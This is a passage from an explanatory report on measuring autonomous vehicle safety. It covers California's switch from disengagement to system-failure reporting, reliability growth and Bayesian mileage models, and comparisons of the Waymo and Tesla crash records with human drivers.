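| Immobilisations | The automation stops driving a car that has nobody at the wheel | – | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Braking above the thresholds described below | Monthly | Monthly | – |
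| Mileage | Miles driven on public roads | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Crashes | Crashes that companies must report to federal regulators | Within 5 days, then updates | Within 5 days, then updates | Within 5 days, then updates |
| Traffic violations | Notices from police, since 1 July 2026 | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |

A company must report hard braking when the car decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared (about half the acceleration due to gravity) for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles an hour). Half a second at 5 metres per second squared would slow the car by only 2.5 metres per second, so it has to brake a little harder or longer to reach the threshold.

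The rule applies only on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or more. The department reasoned that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads, and it wanted to avoid counting sensible reactions as faults. However, a car that sensibly brakes for a child is still counted if the speed limit is 40 miles an hour, though not if it is 25. The company has to identify the object that made the car brake, but the department dropped a proposal that it also explain everything that contributed to the event.

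In some ways the new data are much better. Companies report the time and coordinates of each system failure during testing, so researchers could check whether failures recur at the same junction. The new rules also cover cars in commercial service. In a hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Transportation* (2026), the committee's chair, Lori Wilson, described a blackout in San Francisco the previous December that left over a thousand autonomous vehicles stalled for at least two minutes. The old rules did not require companies to report data on immobilised vehicles.

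Companies must also now complete a minimum mileage at each stage. According to the California DMV, a manufacturer of ordinary-sized cars needs 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for deployment. At Zoox's 2025 average, 50,000 miles would produce less than one disengagement, so completing them would provide little evidence about a car's failure rate.

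Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. Under the old timetable, another disengagement report would have been due on 1 January 2027. The department removed the requirement eight months before that date and didn't ask for a final disengagement report in its instructions for the new reports. The last regular disengagement reports were therefore the ones due on 1 January 2026, which the department published that February.

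### The case for keeping the old count

The strongest argument for the old definition is that it included dangerous mistakes by a system that was working normally. Suppose a test car's sensors and software are running as designed, but the car misjudges the speed of an oncoming van and begins to turn left in front of it. The safety driver brakes and prevents a crash.

Under the old rule, this was clearly a disengagement, because safety required the takeover. Under the new rule, the company has to report it only if the misjudgement counts as a malfunction or degradation of the system. The reporting form lists software issues among the possible causes, but companies could disagree about whether the misjudgement qualifies. The driver's braking wouldn't appear in the hard-braking reports, because those cover only braking in autonomous mode.

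The new measure may therefore be as inconsistent between companies as the old one, while leaving out some of the most important takeovers. Much will depend on how the department interprets "malfunction" in the first disputed cases.

The switch from disengagements to system failures also breaks continuity, because the two rates will not be comparable. A company that reports half as many system failures in 2027 as it reported disengagements in 2025 may have improved its cars, or may simply be counting fewer events. For all its faults, the disengagement average was the only standardised measure of self-driving technology available to the American public in 2020, according to Claims Journal. It was most useful for following one company over a short period, when its cars, roads and reporting habits were unlikely to have changed much.

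California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3061* (2024), introduced by Assembly Member Haney, would have addressed the biggest gap in the reports by requiring companies to report disengagements in deployment as well as in testing. The governor vetoed it that September. The bill would have added miles to the record much faster than disengagements, because companies would have had few disengagements to report for deployed cars with nobody at the wheel.

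An easier option was to require both counts for a year, since companies already had systems for recording disengagements. The 12 months of overlap would have shown how many of the old events each company now classed as system failures, and researchers could then have linked the two series, at least roughly. Instead, the old reports stop at the end of November 2025 and the new monthly ones start about nine months later, in August 2026.

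## Predicting and proving a low failure rate

While California was collecting disengagement reports, engineers and statisticians used them to try to predict how often a test fleet would fail after more testing. They also tried to prove that a car is safe enough to operate without a supervisor, which requires far more driving.

### Growth per mile and growth per year

Engineers have long used reliability growth models to predict failures in ordinary software. In these models, each fault in a program has some chance of causing a failure while the program runs. When one does, engineers fix it and continue testing, so the gaps between failures should get longer. The models extend that pattern to predict the next gap.

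John Musa and Kazuhira Okumoto published a widely used version in 1984. It assumes that each fix lowers the failure rate by the same proportion, a. If the rate starts at λ₀ failures per mile, then after m miles of testing it is

λ(m) = λ₀ / (1 + aλ₀m)

The average distance between failures is 1/λ, so it grows in a straight line:

M(m) = M₀ + am

Suppose a car starts at 100 miles between failures and each fix removes 1% of the failure rate. After 10,000 miles of testing, the distance has doubled to 200. Reaching 400 takes another 20,000 miles, and reaching 800 takes 40,000 more.

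The number of years it takes to double the total miles driven depends on the size of the fleet. A company that drives 10,000 miles every year needs one year for the first doubling, two for the second and four for the third. A company that doubles its mileage every year needs one year for each doubling. Both companies' cars learn equally well from each mile, but only the second company shows exponential growth.

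A doubling time therefore depends on both how much a company learns per mile and how quickly its mileage grows. The trend lines for Tesla show performance against release date, so they can't separate the two. If this model is right, Tesla's performance would improve more slowly once its fleet stopped expanding, even if its engineers kept fixing faults just as effectively.

### What happened when researchers fitted the models

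In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018) analysed California's first two sets of reports, which cover 1,116,605 miles and 5,328 disengagements between September 2014 and November 2016. Using linear regression, they found that disengagements per mile fell as cumulative miles rose. They concluded that self-driving cars were improving but still in a "burn-in" phase, the early period in which a new product fails often.

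Their data for individual companies are less tidy. The table divides miles by disengagements for the six companies with usable figures in both reports.

| Company | Miles, first report | Miles, second report | Miles per disengagement, first report | Miles per disengagement, second report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 424,332 | 635,868 | 1,244 | 5,170 |
| Delphi | 16,661 | 3,090 | 41 | 19 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 1,739 | 673 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
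| Nissan | 1,485 | 4,099 | 14 | 141 |
| Bosch | 935 | 983 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Cruise | 285 | 9,730 | 2.1 | 65 |

Cruise improved 31-fold in about 10,000 miles, while Waymo improved fourfold over a million. Cruise started with a car that failed every two miles, so it probably had many easy faults to fix. Delphi and Bosch got worse. With results this varied, cumulative mileage is a poor guide to how reliable a particular company's car will be. Miles also accumulate over time, so a correlation with mileage would appear even if the improvement came from better sensors or work in simulation.

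In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) tested how well growth models predict. They counted 528 disengagements in 51 months of Waymo's reports. After each one, eight models used the distances between disengagements so far to forecast the distance to the next.

If a model's median forecasts are unbiased, the car should run longer than forecast half the time. Most of the models failed this check. Forecasts from the Goel–Okumoto model, which assumes a limited number of faults that testing eventually finds, were too optimistic. Those from other models were too pessimistic, and the Musa–Okumoto model came closest to half.

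The researchers then adjusted each model for its past errors. If the car had fallen short of a model's median 70% of the time, for example, the adjustment would shorten that model's later forecasts. The adjusted models agreed much better, and the best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles at the end of the data.

With a constant failure rate, that median implies an average of about 10,000 to 11,500 miles. Waymo's reported average for 2018 was 11,000, so the models added little to what anyone could have calculated from the latest report. The test was also limited by its data, which gave only monthly totals, so Zhao and colleagues placed each month's disengagements at random points along that month's mileage. They repeated this to check that it didn't affect the results, but the method still can't show whether real disengagements came in clusters.

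From December 2017, companies had to report the date of each disengagement. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses these dates to study four companies until November 2019. It models the failure rate per 1,000 miles as varying over calendar time rather than with mileage, which makes its results easier to compare with a doubling time.

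| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Rate per 1,000 miles at the start | Rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2,710,136 | 224 | About 0.1 | About 0.05 |
| Cruise | 1,278,661 | 154 | 0.2 | About 0.05 |
| Pony.ai | 190,871 | 43 | 10 | About 0.1 |
| Zoox | 97,780 | 58 | About 0.6 | About 0.6 |

The disengagement rate fell for Waymo, Cruise and Pony.ai and stayed flat for Zoox. Pony.ai's hundredfold improvement is doubtful, because all its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little. Waymo's progress was less steady than it appears in the table. Its fitted curve starts at 0.076, rises to 0.094 after eight months and falls to 0.056, so the distance between disengagements grew by only about a third over the two years. Cruise's grew about fivefold, doubling roughly every 10 months.

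Hong and colleagues also fitted a flexible curve that could follow changes in the data. It matched the records of Waymo, Cruise and Pony.ai better than any of the standard formulas, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. Progress at these companies was apparently more irregular than those formulas assume. The researchers found no sign that some cars in a fleet failed more often than others. This is what we would expect if all the cars ran the same software.

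They did not use their curves to forecast. To show how such forecasts would have done, the next table extends the curves to the middle of the 2020 and 2025 reporting years and compares them with the averages the companies later reported.

| Company | Curve, 2020 | Reported, 2020 | Curve, 2025 | Reported, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 25,000 miles | 29,945 miles | 2 million miles | 19,234 miles |
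| Cruise | 41,000 miles | 28,520 miles | – | – |
| Zoox | 1,700 miles | 1,627 miles | 1,700 miles | 60,682 miles |

The forecasts for 2020 are fairly accurate. For 2025, Waymo's forecast is too optimistic by a factor of about 100, and Zoox's is too pessimistic by a factor of 36. Waymo's curve assumes that failures eventually run out, but the company kept testing new vehicles in new places, and the reports stopped covering its most established driving. Zoox's flat curve was based on only 58 disengagements and could not predict the later improvement. Growth models can help a company plan its next year of testing, but these results give little reason to trust their forecasts five years ahead.

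### How many miles it takes to prove a rate

Disengagements are common enough to study as a trend, but deaths are so rare that a test fleet may never cause one. Researchers therefore have to work out what they can conclude from a record with no deaths.

If a car fails at a constant rate of λ per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a failure is e^(−λn), the survival curve used earlier for time horizons. Suppose it does complete n miles without a failure. We can rule out any rate that would have made this less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains possible satisfies

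e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that it averages at least a given distance between failures, a car has to drive three times that distance without one. Statisticians call this the rule of three. California requires a manufacturer to drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver. Even with no failures, those miles would show only that the manufacturer's cars average at least 16,700 miles between failures.

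Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, or one every 92 million miles. Self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

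That is the best case, because a single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Researchers would need to observe 96 deaths to measure a death rate like the human one to within 20%, instead of just showing that it is low enough. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so under 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

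The 95% means that cars worse than human drivers would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test, not that the cars have a 95% chance of being as safe as human drivers.

The calculation also assumes that the car and its roads don't change, although no company would leave its software unchanged for 12 years. In December 2025, experts were still debating this assumption on a system safety mailing list, in a thread titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. One participant, who had worked on the alternative method described below, accepted that the assumption is normally wrong but defended the calculation as a check on exaggerated claims, because mileage that can't support a company's claim under ideal conditions can't support it under real ones either.

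### Counting evidence from before the test

RAND's method ignores everything engineers knew about a car before it went on the road. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes an alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, that takes that knowledge into account.

A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it with evidence. Nobody can justify a complete prior for the death rate of a new car, but engineers might be able to defend a single statement, such as 90% confidence that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. Many priors fit that statement. The method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion, so the result doesn't depend on convenient assumptions about the rest of the prior.

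After a clean record, the least favourable prior has only two possibilities. Either the car is exactly 100 times safer than a human driver, or it is only just worse than one. (A much worse car would be easier to rule out, because it would probably have killed someone already.) Let ε be the lower death rate and p the human one. After n miles without a death,

odds that the car is safe enough = prior odds × e^((p − ε)n)

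Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means 19 to 1. To get from 90% to 95%, the clean record has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. That is 206 million fewer than RAND's figure, and it cuts the time for the 100-car fleet from 12.5 years to about three.

The number of miles saved depends entirely on the prior. Engineers who are already 95% confident don't need to drive at all. Those who start at even odds need 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's 275 million. Those who are only 10% confident (odds of 1 to 9) need 476 million, far more than RAND's.

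The main question is therefore where 90% confidence could come from. Zhao and colleagues suggest building a simple safety system that can stop the car and doesn't rely on machine learning, so that engineers can verify it by conventional methods. Simulation and the record of similar systems could add support. Zhao and colleagues admit that more research is needed on how to justify such strong beliefs for self-driving cars. The method shows how much of the proof that a car is safe comes from driving and how much from engineering judgement, though the proof remains difficult.

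With the same 90% prior, a single death would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The prior allows for cars so safe that a death would be almost impossible, which makes a death strong evidence that the car belongs to the other 10%.

Software updates cause a similar problem. Suppose one version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the company releases another. If engineers were certain that the new version was no worse, it would need no further testing. If they were 99% sure, it would need about 19 million miles. If they were 80% sure, it would need 170 million. That is more than the original version needed, because the method no longer directly assumes that the new version is probably 100 times safer than a human. A company that updates its cars every few weeks could not drive that far between releases.

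### When the supervisor changes with the car

Zhao and colleagues argue against using disengagements as a substitute for deaths, even though disengagements happen thousands of times more often and the same researchers had shown that growth models can forecast them. The disengagement rate depends on the person supervising the car as well as on the car. The supervisor sometimes takes over unnecessarily and sometimes misses a real danger that passes without harm, and how often each happens changes as the car improves.

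Lambert's growing complacency with Tesla's version 14 is one example. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also warns that the disengagement rate may fall as drivers come to trust a car, even if the system hasn't changed.

Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles. At first its driver catches 90% of these mistakes and also takes over unnecessarily once every 1,000 miles, so there are 1.9 disengagements per 1,000 miles, or one every 526 miles. A year later the car makes mistakes at the same rate, but the driver trusts it. The driver now catches only 70% of the mistakes and takes over unnecessarily once every 5,000 miles, so there are 0.9 disengagements per 1,000 miles, or one every 1,111 miles.

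The distance between disengagements has more than doubled, although the car is the same. It rose partly because dangerous mistakes that nobody catches have become three times as frequent, from one every 10,000 miles to one every 3,300.

Evidence from professional test drivers suggests that both kinds of error matter. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) summarises an analysis of reports up to 2020, which found that test drivers had started 80% of disengagements, because they felt uncomfortable or wanted to be careful. An earlier study found that disengagements started by the car became rarer with experience, while those started by drivers remained frequent. This may be because the cars improved faster than the drivers' trust in them, in which case total disengagements would understate progress.

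The human share is quite different in other samples. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) reports that people started about half of Waymo's disengagements in a sample from 2014 to 2016, but only 25% of disengagements in a later study of several companies. If the human share can vary from 25% to 80%, two companies with the same average may be measuring largely different things.

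Drivers' skill at taking over matters as well as their trust in the car. In California's early reports, test drivers took an average of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds to take control after an alert, and researchers expected this time to lengthen as drivers became more comfortable. Song and colleagues studied 168 crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the car had been driving itself. A disengagement occurred in 24% of them, and in about two-thirds of those cases the collision came immediately afterwards. A takeover that comes too late to prevent a crash still counts as one disengagement, the same as a successful one.

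The second objection is that a falling disengagement rate doesn't mean every update is an improvement, as Tesla's faulty 14.3.2 release showed. A growth model can't detect a bad update until failures occur sooner than expected. The forecast that matters most for safety is the one for the software now on the road, which is also the version with the least evidence.

Zhao and colleagues see one possible role for growth models in a safety case. A forecast could provide the prior for their Bayesian method, so that years of earlier testing would still count as evidence. Engineers would first have to remove unnecessary takeovers from the record and add the dangers that drivers had missed. They would also need to show that forecasts made with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time, which researchers have rarely checked.

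Even an accurate failure rate would not measure everything people mean by safety. In the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mailing-list discussion, Koopman (2025) argued that it also matters whether a car drives negligently or shifts risk from one group of people to another. A car could match the human death rate on average and still be unacceptable for either reason.

### Reading the trend as growth in ability

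The distance between disengagements can grow because the car improves, because its supervisor becomes more tolerant, or because it drives on easier roads. These effects multiply, so the doublings from each add up to the total number of doublings. Tesla's fourfold gain between versions 13.2 and 14.3, for example, is two doublings in 16 months. If more tolerant supervisors accounted for one of them, the car's ability would have doubled only once in that time.

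In the example above, fairly modest changes in a driver's behaviour produced a doubling. Trust may not account for a whole doubling in practice, but the possibility is hard to dismiss.

However, there is a limit to how much drivers' trust can lengthen the distance between interventions. Once drivers have stopped making unnecessary takeovers, the distance can grow further only if the car improves or they let real mistakes pass. For trust alone to explain Zoox's 37-fold gain since 2020, its test drivers would have had to ignore 97% of the problems that once made them take over, and many of those would presumably have ended in crashes. A large gain over several years is therefore better evidence that the car has improved than a doubling between two releases.

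Waymo's simulator replays can remove some of the driver's influence. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers more than 6.1 million miles, counts actual collisions plus the takeovers that would have led to contact in simulation if the driver had not intervened. This excludes needless takeovers, so a nervous driver no longer makes the car look worse. The count still misses mistakes that a trusting driver let pass without harm. To find those, a company would also have to review a random sample of the miles in which nobody took over.

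## What is counted when nobody sits at the wheel

Waymo's simulator replays still begin with a driver taking over. Once a car drives with nobody at the wheel, those takeovers stop, so the miles between them can no longer be counted. The car can still make the same mistakes, but they appear in other records or go unrecorded.

In the 60-mile drive described at the start, the owner had to brake for a red light. A driverless car at that light might brake late and stop over the line, and nobody would record anything. It might run the light, which would be recorded as a traffic violation only if the police noticed. Or it might hit another car, and the company would have to report a crash. If a street is blocked, the record is instead a request to a remote assistant and, if the advice doesn't help, a stopped vehicle that someone has to collect.

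Crashes have become the main measure of driverless cars because they are the best recorded of these failures and the only ones with a good equivalent in human driving.

### How far people drive between crashes

The figure for human drivers depends on whether one counts crashes or the vehicles in them. Waymo cites 2022 national totals of 10.5 million vehicles in police-reported crashes and 3.2 trillion miles driven, or one crashed vehicle per 304,000 miles. Dividing the same mileage by the 5.9 million crashes gives 540,000 miles, but that is the wrong figure to compare with a company's fleet. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, each driver has crashed after 100 miles, though there was only one crash in 200 miles of driving.

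The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, estimates that the police get no report of 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone. If we include these, the average American vehicle probably crashes once every 120,000 to 210,000 miles.

According to Electrek, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's FSD programme, said that miles per critical intervention should reach the "equivalent of human miles between collision" before Tesla removes the supervising driver. Electrek put this at 700,000 miles, citing NHTSA. That distance is more than twice the distance between police-reported crashes, and close to Tesla's own estimate for crashes severe enough to set off an airbag.

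The table gives these distances in hours and shows how many times Tesla's distance between critical disengagements would have to double to match them. The national rows start from the tracker's June 2026 average of 1,950 miles, or 49 hours at 40 miles an hour. The city rows use human crash rates that Waymo calculated for the streets where it operates. They start from version 14.3's city average of 853 miles, or 28 hours at 30 miles an hour.

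| Human benchmark | Miles | Hours | Doublings Tesla still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash, national | 304,000 | 7,600 | 7.3 |
| Airbag crash, national (Tesla's estimate) | 660,000 | 16,500 | 8.4 |
| Elluswamy's threshold | 700,000 | 17,500 | 8.5 |
| Injury crash, city, including unreported ones | 265,000 | 8,800 | 8.3 |
| Airbag crash, city | 621,000 | 20,700 | 9.5 |
| Crash with serious injury or death, city | 4.7 million | 157,000 | 12.4 |

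Elluswamy's threshold equals two years of driving day and night. In early 2025, Electrek calculated that Tesla needed a 1,400-fold improvement to reach it. The tracker's average has since quadrupled, so Tesla still needs a 360-fold improvement. Tesla would reach the threshold in late 2030 at the six-month doubling time measured since version 13.2.9, or in 2036 at the 14-month doubling time for the whole record.

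The threshold counts every critical intervention as a prevented collision, but some prevented only a near miss or an illegal turn. If only one in ten prevented a collision, 70,000 miles between interventions would be enough, and Tesla would need five more doublings instead of eight and a half. Dangerous mistakes that drivers miss raise the number of miles needed.

Waymo removed its safety drivers when it was still far short of 700,000 miles. Roth estimated that it was then driving about 30,000 city miles between disengagements. Electrek thought 10,000 to 20,000 miles could be enough for a company that kept to a limited area and had remote operators to help. Tesla is only about two and a half to three and a half doublings from that range, but the range applies to a robotaxi service in selected cities, not to a car that can drive itself wherever its owner wants to go.

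### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo publishes the crashes from these miles alongside an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police records and traffic volumes from the same counties, leaving out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because busy central streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, but doesn't adjust the rates for airbag crashes or serious injuries. All the counts include crashes that were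 someone else's fault.

The next table shows the results, with crash counts calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The 95% intervals assume that Waymo's crashes are independent and that the human rate is known exactly.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Waymo's miles per crash (95% interval) | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 1.5 million (1.3 to 1.7 million) | 82% (79% to 85%) |
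| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 3.4 million (2.7 to 4.3 million) | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 90 million (31 to 440 million) | 95% (85% to 99%) |

Chance can't explain reductions this large, so the main uncertainty is the estimate for human drivers. Without the adjustment for unreported injuries, the reduction in injury crashes would still be 74%, rather than 82%.

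The choice of human benchmark affects the results for individual cities more. Waymo's injury crash rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo therefore reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, although its cars have slightly more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco.

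The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, many of them in old cars. That makes it the right benchmark for whether replacing ordinary traffic with Waymo's cars would prevent injuries, but the comparison doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person in a new car with automatic emergency braking. Waymo compared its cars with a model of an attentive driver in earlier research, but it says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for such drivers. Waymo also couldn't adjust for the time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

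Waymo's advantage over human drivers is larger at junctions than in front-to-rear collisions. Its cars had 15 injury crashes at junctions, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. In front-to-rear collisions they had 88, compared with an expected 169. Those 88 make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and better software has only a limited ability to prevent another driver from running into the back of a stopped car.

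This may be one reason Waymo's advantage has stopped growing on the broader measures. Waymo also reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in an earlier update, at about 170 million miles. If its cars had gone twice as far between injury crashes in the 100 million miles since then, the cumulative reduction would have risen to about 85%, but it stayed at 82%. The reduction in serious-injury crashes rose from 92% to 94% at 220 million miles (Quartz, 2026) and then to 95%, but three crashes are too few to establish a trend. The measure that replaces disengagements has therefore shown a high level of safety but no clear doubling.

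### Who has checked it

Waymo's researchers have published their method in peer-reviewed papers, the latest covering 56.7 million miles. The company applies the same method to newer data and publishes its mileage and the identifying numbers of its crash reports, so others can repeat the calculation. But Waymo chose the benchmarks, so repeating the calculation is not an independent check.

For its own comparison, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, had its researchers read 736 federal reports of crashes involving automated vehicles. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of these crashes to the police, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

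On that basis, TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or one crash every 780,000 miles and one every 246,000. At that rate, Waymo would have had about 64 such crashes in its 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, which puts the 95% interval for the 68% reduction at roughly 60% to 76%. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

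The two analyses differ more on San Francisco. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes there, while Waymo found 90% fewer injury crashes. Both results could be right, because IIHS also counted crashes that damaged only property and covered earlier years. Waymo's high estimate of the city's human crash rate could also explain some of the gap. In Austin, where the sample was small, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers.

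IIHS depended on Waymo to report its own mileage. Other companies don't have to publish theirs, so IIHS couldn't calculate their crash rates. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey warned that the present reporting system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. In the same article, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argued that safety dashboards can serve as public relations and play down traffic jams, unusual cases and minor incidents.

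Minor incidents are much more common. Federal rules define a crash as any physical contact with a vehicle, a person or property, and Infobae counted 797 for Waymo in six months. At the roughly four million miles a week that Waymo's cars were driving, that is about one every 130,000 miles. Many were trivial. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions between vehicles or with objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile an hour. Waymo's distance between "crashes" could therefore be 130,000 miles, 1.5 million or 90 million, depending on how serious a crash has to be to count.

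Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* adds that Waymo still hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately. That is consistent with RAND's calculation that even a fleet with no deaths would need to drive 275 million miles to make that comparison.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla published its first safety report on its robotaxis in October 2026. By 18 October the cars had driven 5 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) with no injury crashes, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, according to *5 млн км без единой аварии* (2026). The article's headline, "5 million km without a single accident", overstates the report's findings, which don't rule out minor crashes.

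Tesla estimated that human drivers would have caused nine injuries and four airbag crashes over the same distance. If we treat those as expected numbers of crashes, a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of no injury crashes and a 1 in 55 chance of no airbag crashes. The fleet's record of no such crashes is therefore good evidence that these cars injure people less often than the drivers in Tesla's benchmark, provided the benchmark suits the streets the cars use.

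Having no injury crashes in 3.1 million miles doesn't show that Tesla's robotaxis match Waymo's injury crash rate. A fleet with Waymo's rate would average about two injury crashes over that distance, and would have none about one time in eight. By the rule of three, we can say with 95% confidence only that Tesla's robotaxis average at least a million miles between injury crashes. Tesla also began its Austin service with employees in the passenger seat who could stop the car, and any miles they supervised are not evidence of how safe the cars are without supervision.

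An earlier count reported by Electrek looks much worse, with 14 crashes involving the Austin robotaxis in roughly 800,000 miles up to February 2026, or one every 57,000 miles. Electrek called this about four times the human rate. But federal reports include any contact, even the minor kind that human crash statistics leave out. If 22% of the 14 were serious enough to report to the police, as IIHS found for automated vehicles generally, Tesla had about three such crashes, or one every 260,000 miles, which is close to the IIHS figure for human drivers.

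A comparison with Waymo avoids this problem because both companies must report any contact. Tesla's robotaxis had more than twice as many contacts per mile as Waymo's cars, although the periods and streets were different. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but fourteen events are too few to measure its size.

The crash rate may also be rising. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, argued in November that robotaxi crashes had risen faster than robotaxi mileage in the latest federal reports. This doesn't establish the title's claim, because a rising crash rate can still be below the human rate.

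### Supervised Teslas

Tesla has far more data on owners' cars. Its October 2026 report covers 9.48 billion miles driven with FSD (Supervised) in North America over 12 months, with 1,579 major collisions, which are those that set off an airbag or another restraint. A minor collision is one that changes the car's speed by at least 8 kilometres an hour within 150 milliseconds without doing so. Tesla Mag gives the comparisons:

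| Who is driving | Miles per major collision | Miles per minor collision |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD (Supervised) | 6,006,200 | 1,760,823 |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2,031,221 | 685,390 |
| Tesla driven manually, without them | 845,915 | 285,435 |
| Average American vehicle, estimated | 660,164 | 225,322 |

Active safety features include automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. With 1,579 collisions, random variation could change the first figure by only about 5% either way.

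Tesla advertises the ninefold gap between the top and bottom rows, but the bottom row probably makes the average driver look worse than they are. Tesla calculated it by dividing national mileage by the estimated number of vehicles in a federal sample of crashes, including vehicles whose airbags did not go off. Waymo's benchmark for airbags in a driver's own car is one deployment every 943,000 miles, even on city streets, where crashes are more frequent. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman called an earlier version of Tesla's comparison "marketing puffery" and pointed out that the average American car is more than 12 years old.

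The threefold gap with manually driven Teslas is more informative, because the cars are similar and Tesla records their collisions in the same way. Some of it still comes from where people use FSD. The European safety dossier from Tesla breaks down its North American collisions from January to October 2025 by type of road:

| Road | Reduction in major collisions with FSD (95% interval) | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles |
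|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 45% (34% to 54%) | 63% | 46% |
| Main roads | 69% (55% to 78%) | 11% | 10% |
| Busy local roads | 50% (41% to 57%) | 22% | 33% |
| Minor local roads | 40% (21% to 55%) | 4% | 11% |

In those data, cars on FSD drove 2.5 times as far between major collisions as manually driven Teslas. Adjusting the manual figure to match the FSD cars' mix of roads lowers the ratio to 2.0. Weather and other conditions that Tesla couldn't adjust for could reduce it further.

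A smaller dataset from Australia and New Zealand shows a smaller advantage. techAU's *Driving with FSD enabled is definitively safer* reports 40% fewer collisions than in manually driven Teslas over the system's first year there. Teslas using FSD had about 90 collisions in 160 million kilometres, so the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 26% to 52%.

These figures all measure the driver and the software together. Every car had a driver who was supposed to prevent collisions, and Tesla's dossier lists the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for the low collision rate. A record of one major collision every six million miles therefore doesn't show how often the software would crash alone.

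Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact. This keeps a software failure from counting as a manual crash because the driver took over at the last moment. But if a driver takes control of a skidding car and hits a barrier six seconds later, the collision counts as manual.

Sources disagree on whether miles per collision are rising or falling. In February 2026, Tesla reported 830 major collisions in 4.4 billion miles, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. The October figure is 13% better. Motorhead claims that miles per collision have fallen. It counts 950 crashes with airbag deployments in federal reports on Tesla's driver assistance for January to September, well over twice as many as a year earlier. Owners also did 42%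 of their FSD driving in cities, up from 36% a year before, which would raise the crash rate even if the software stayed the same.

Raw counts are even harder to interpret. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, reported 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. Both numbers tend to rise with mileage, so they can't show whether the system became more dangerous per mile.

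### Asking for help from a distance

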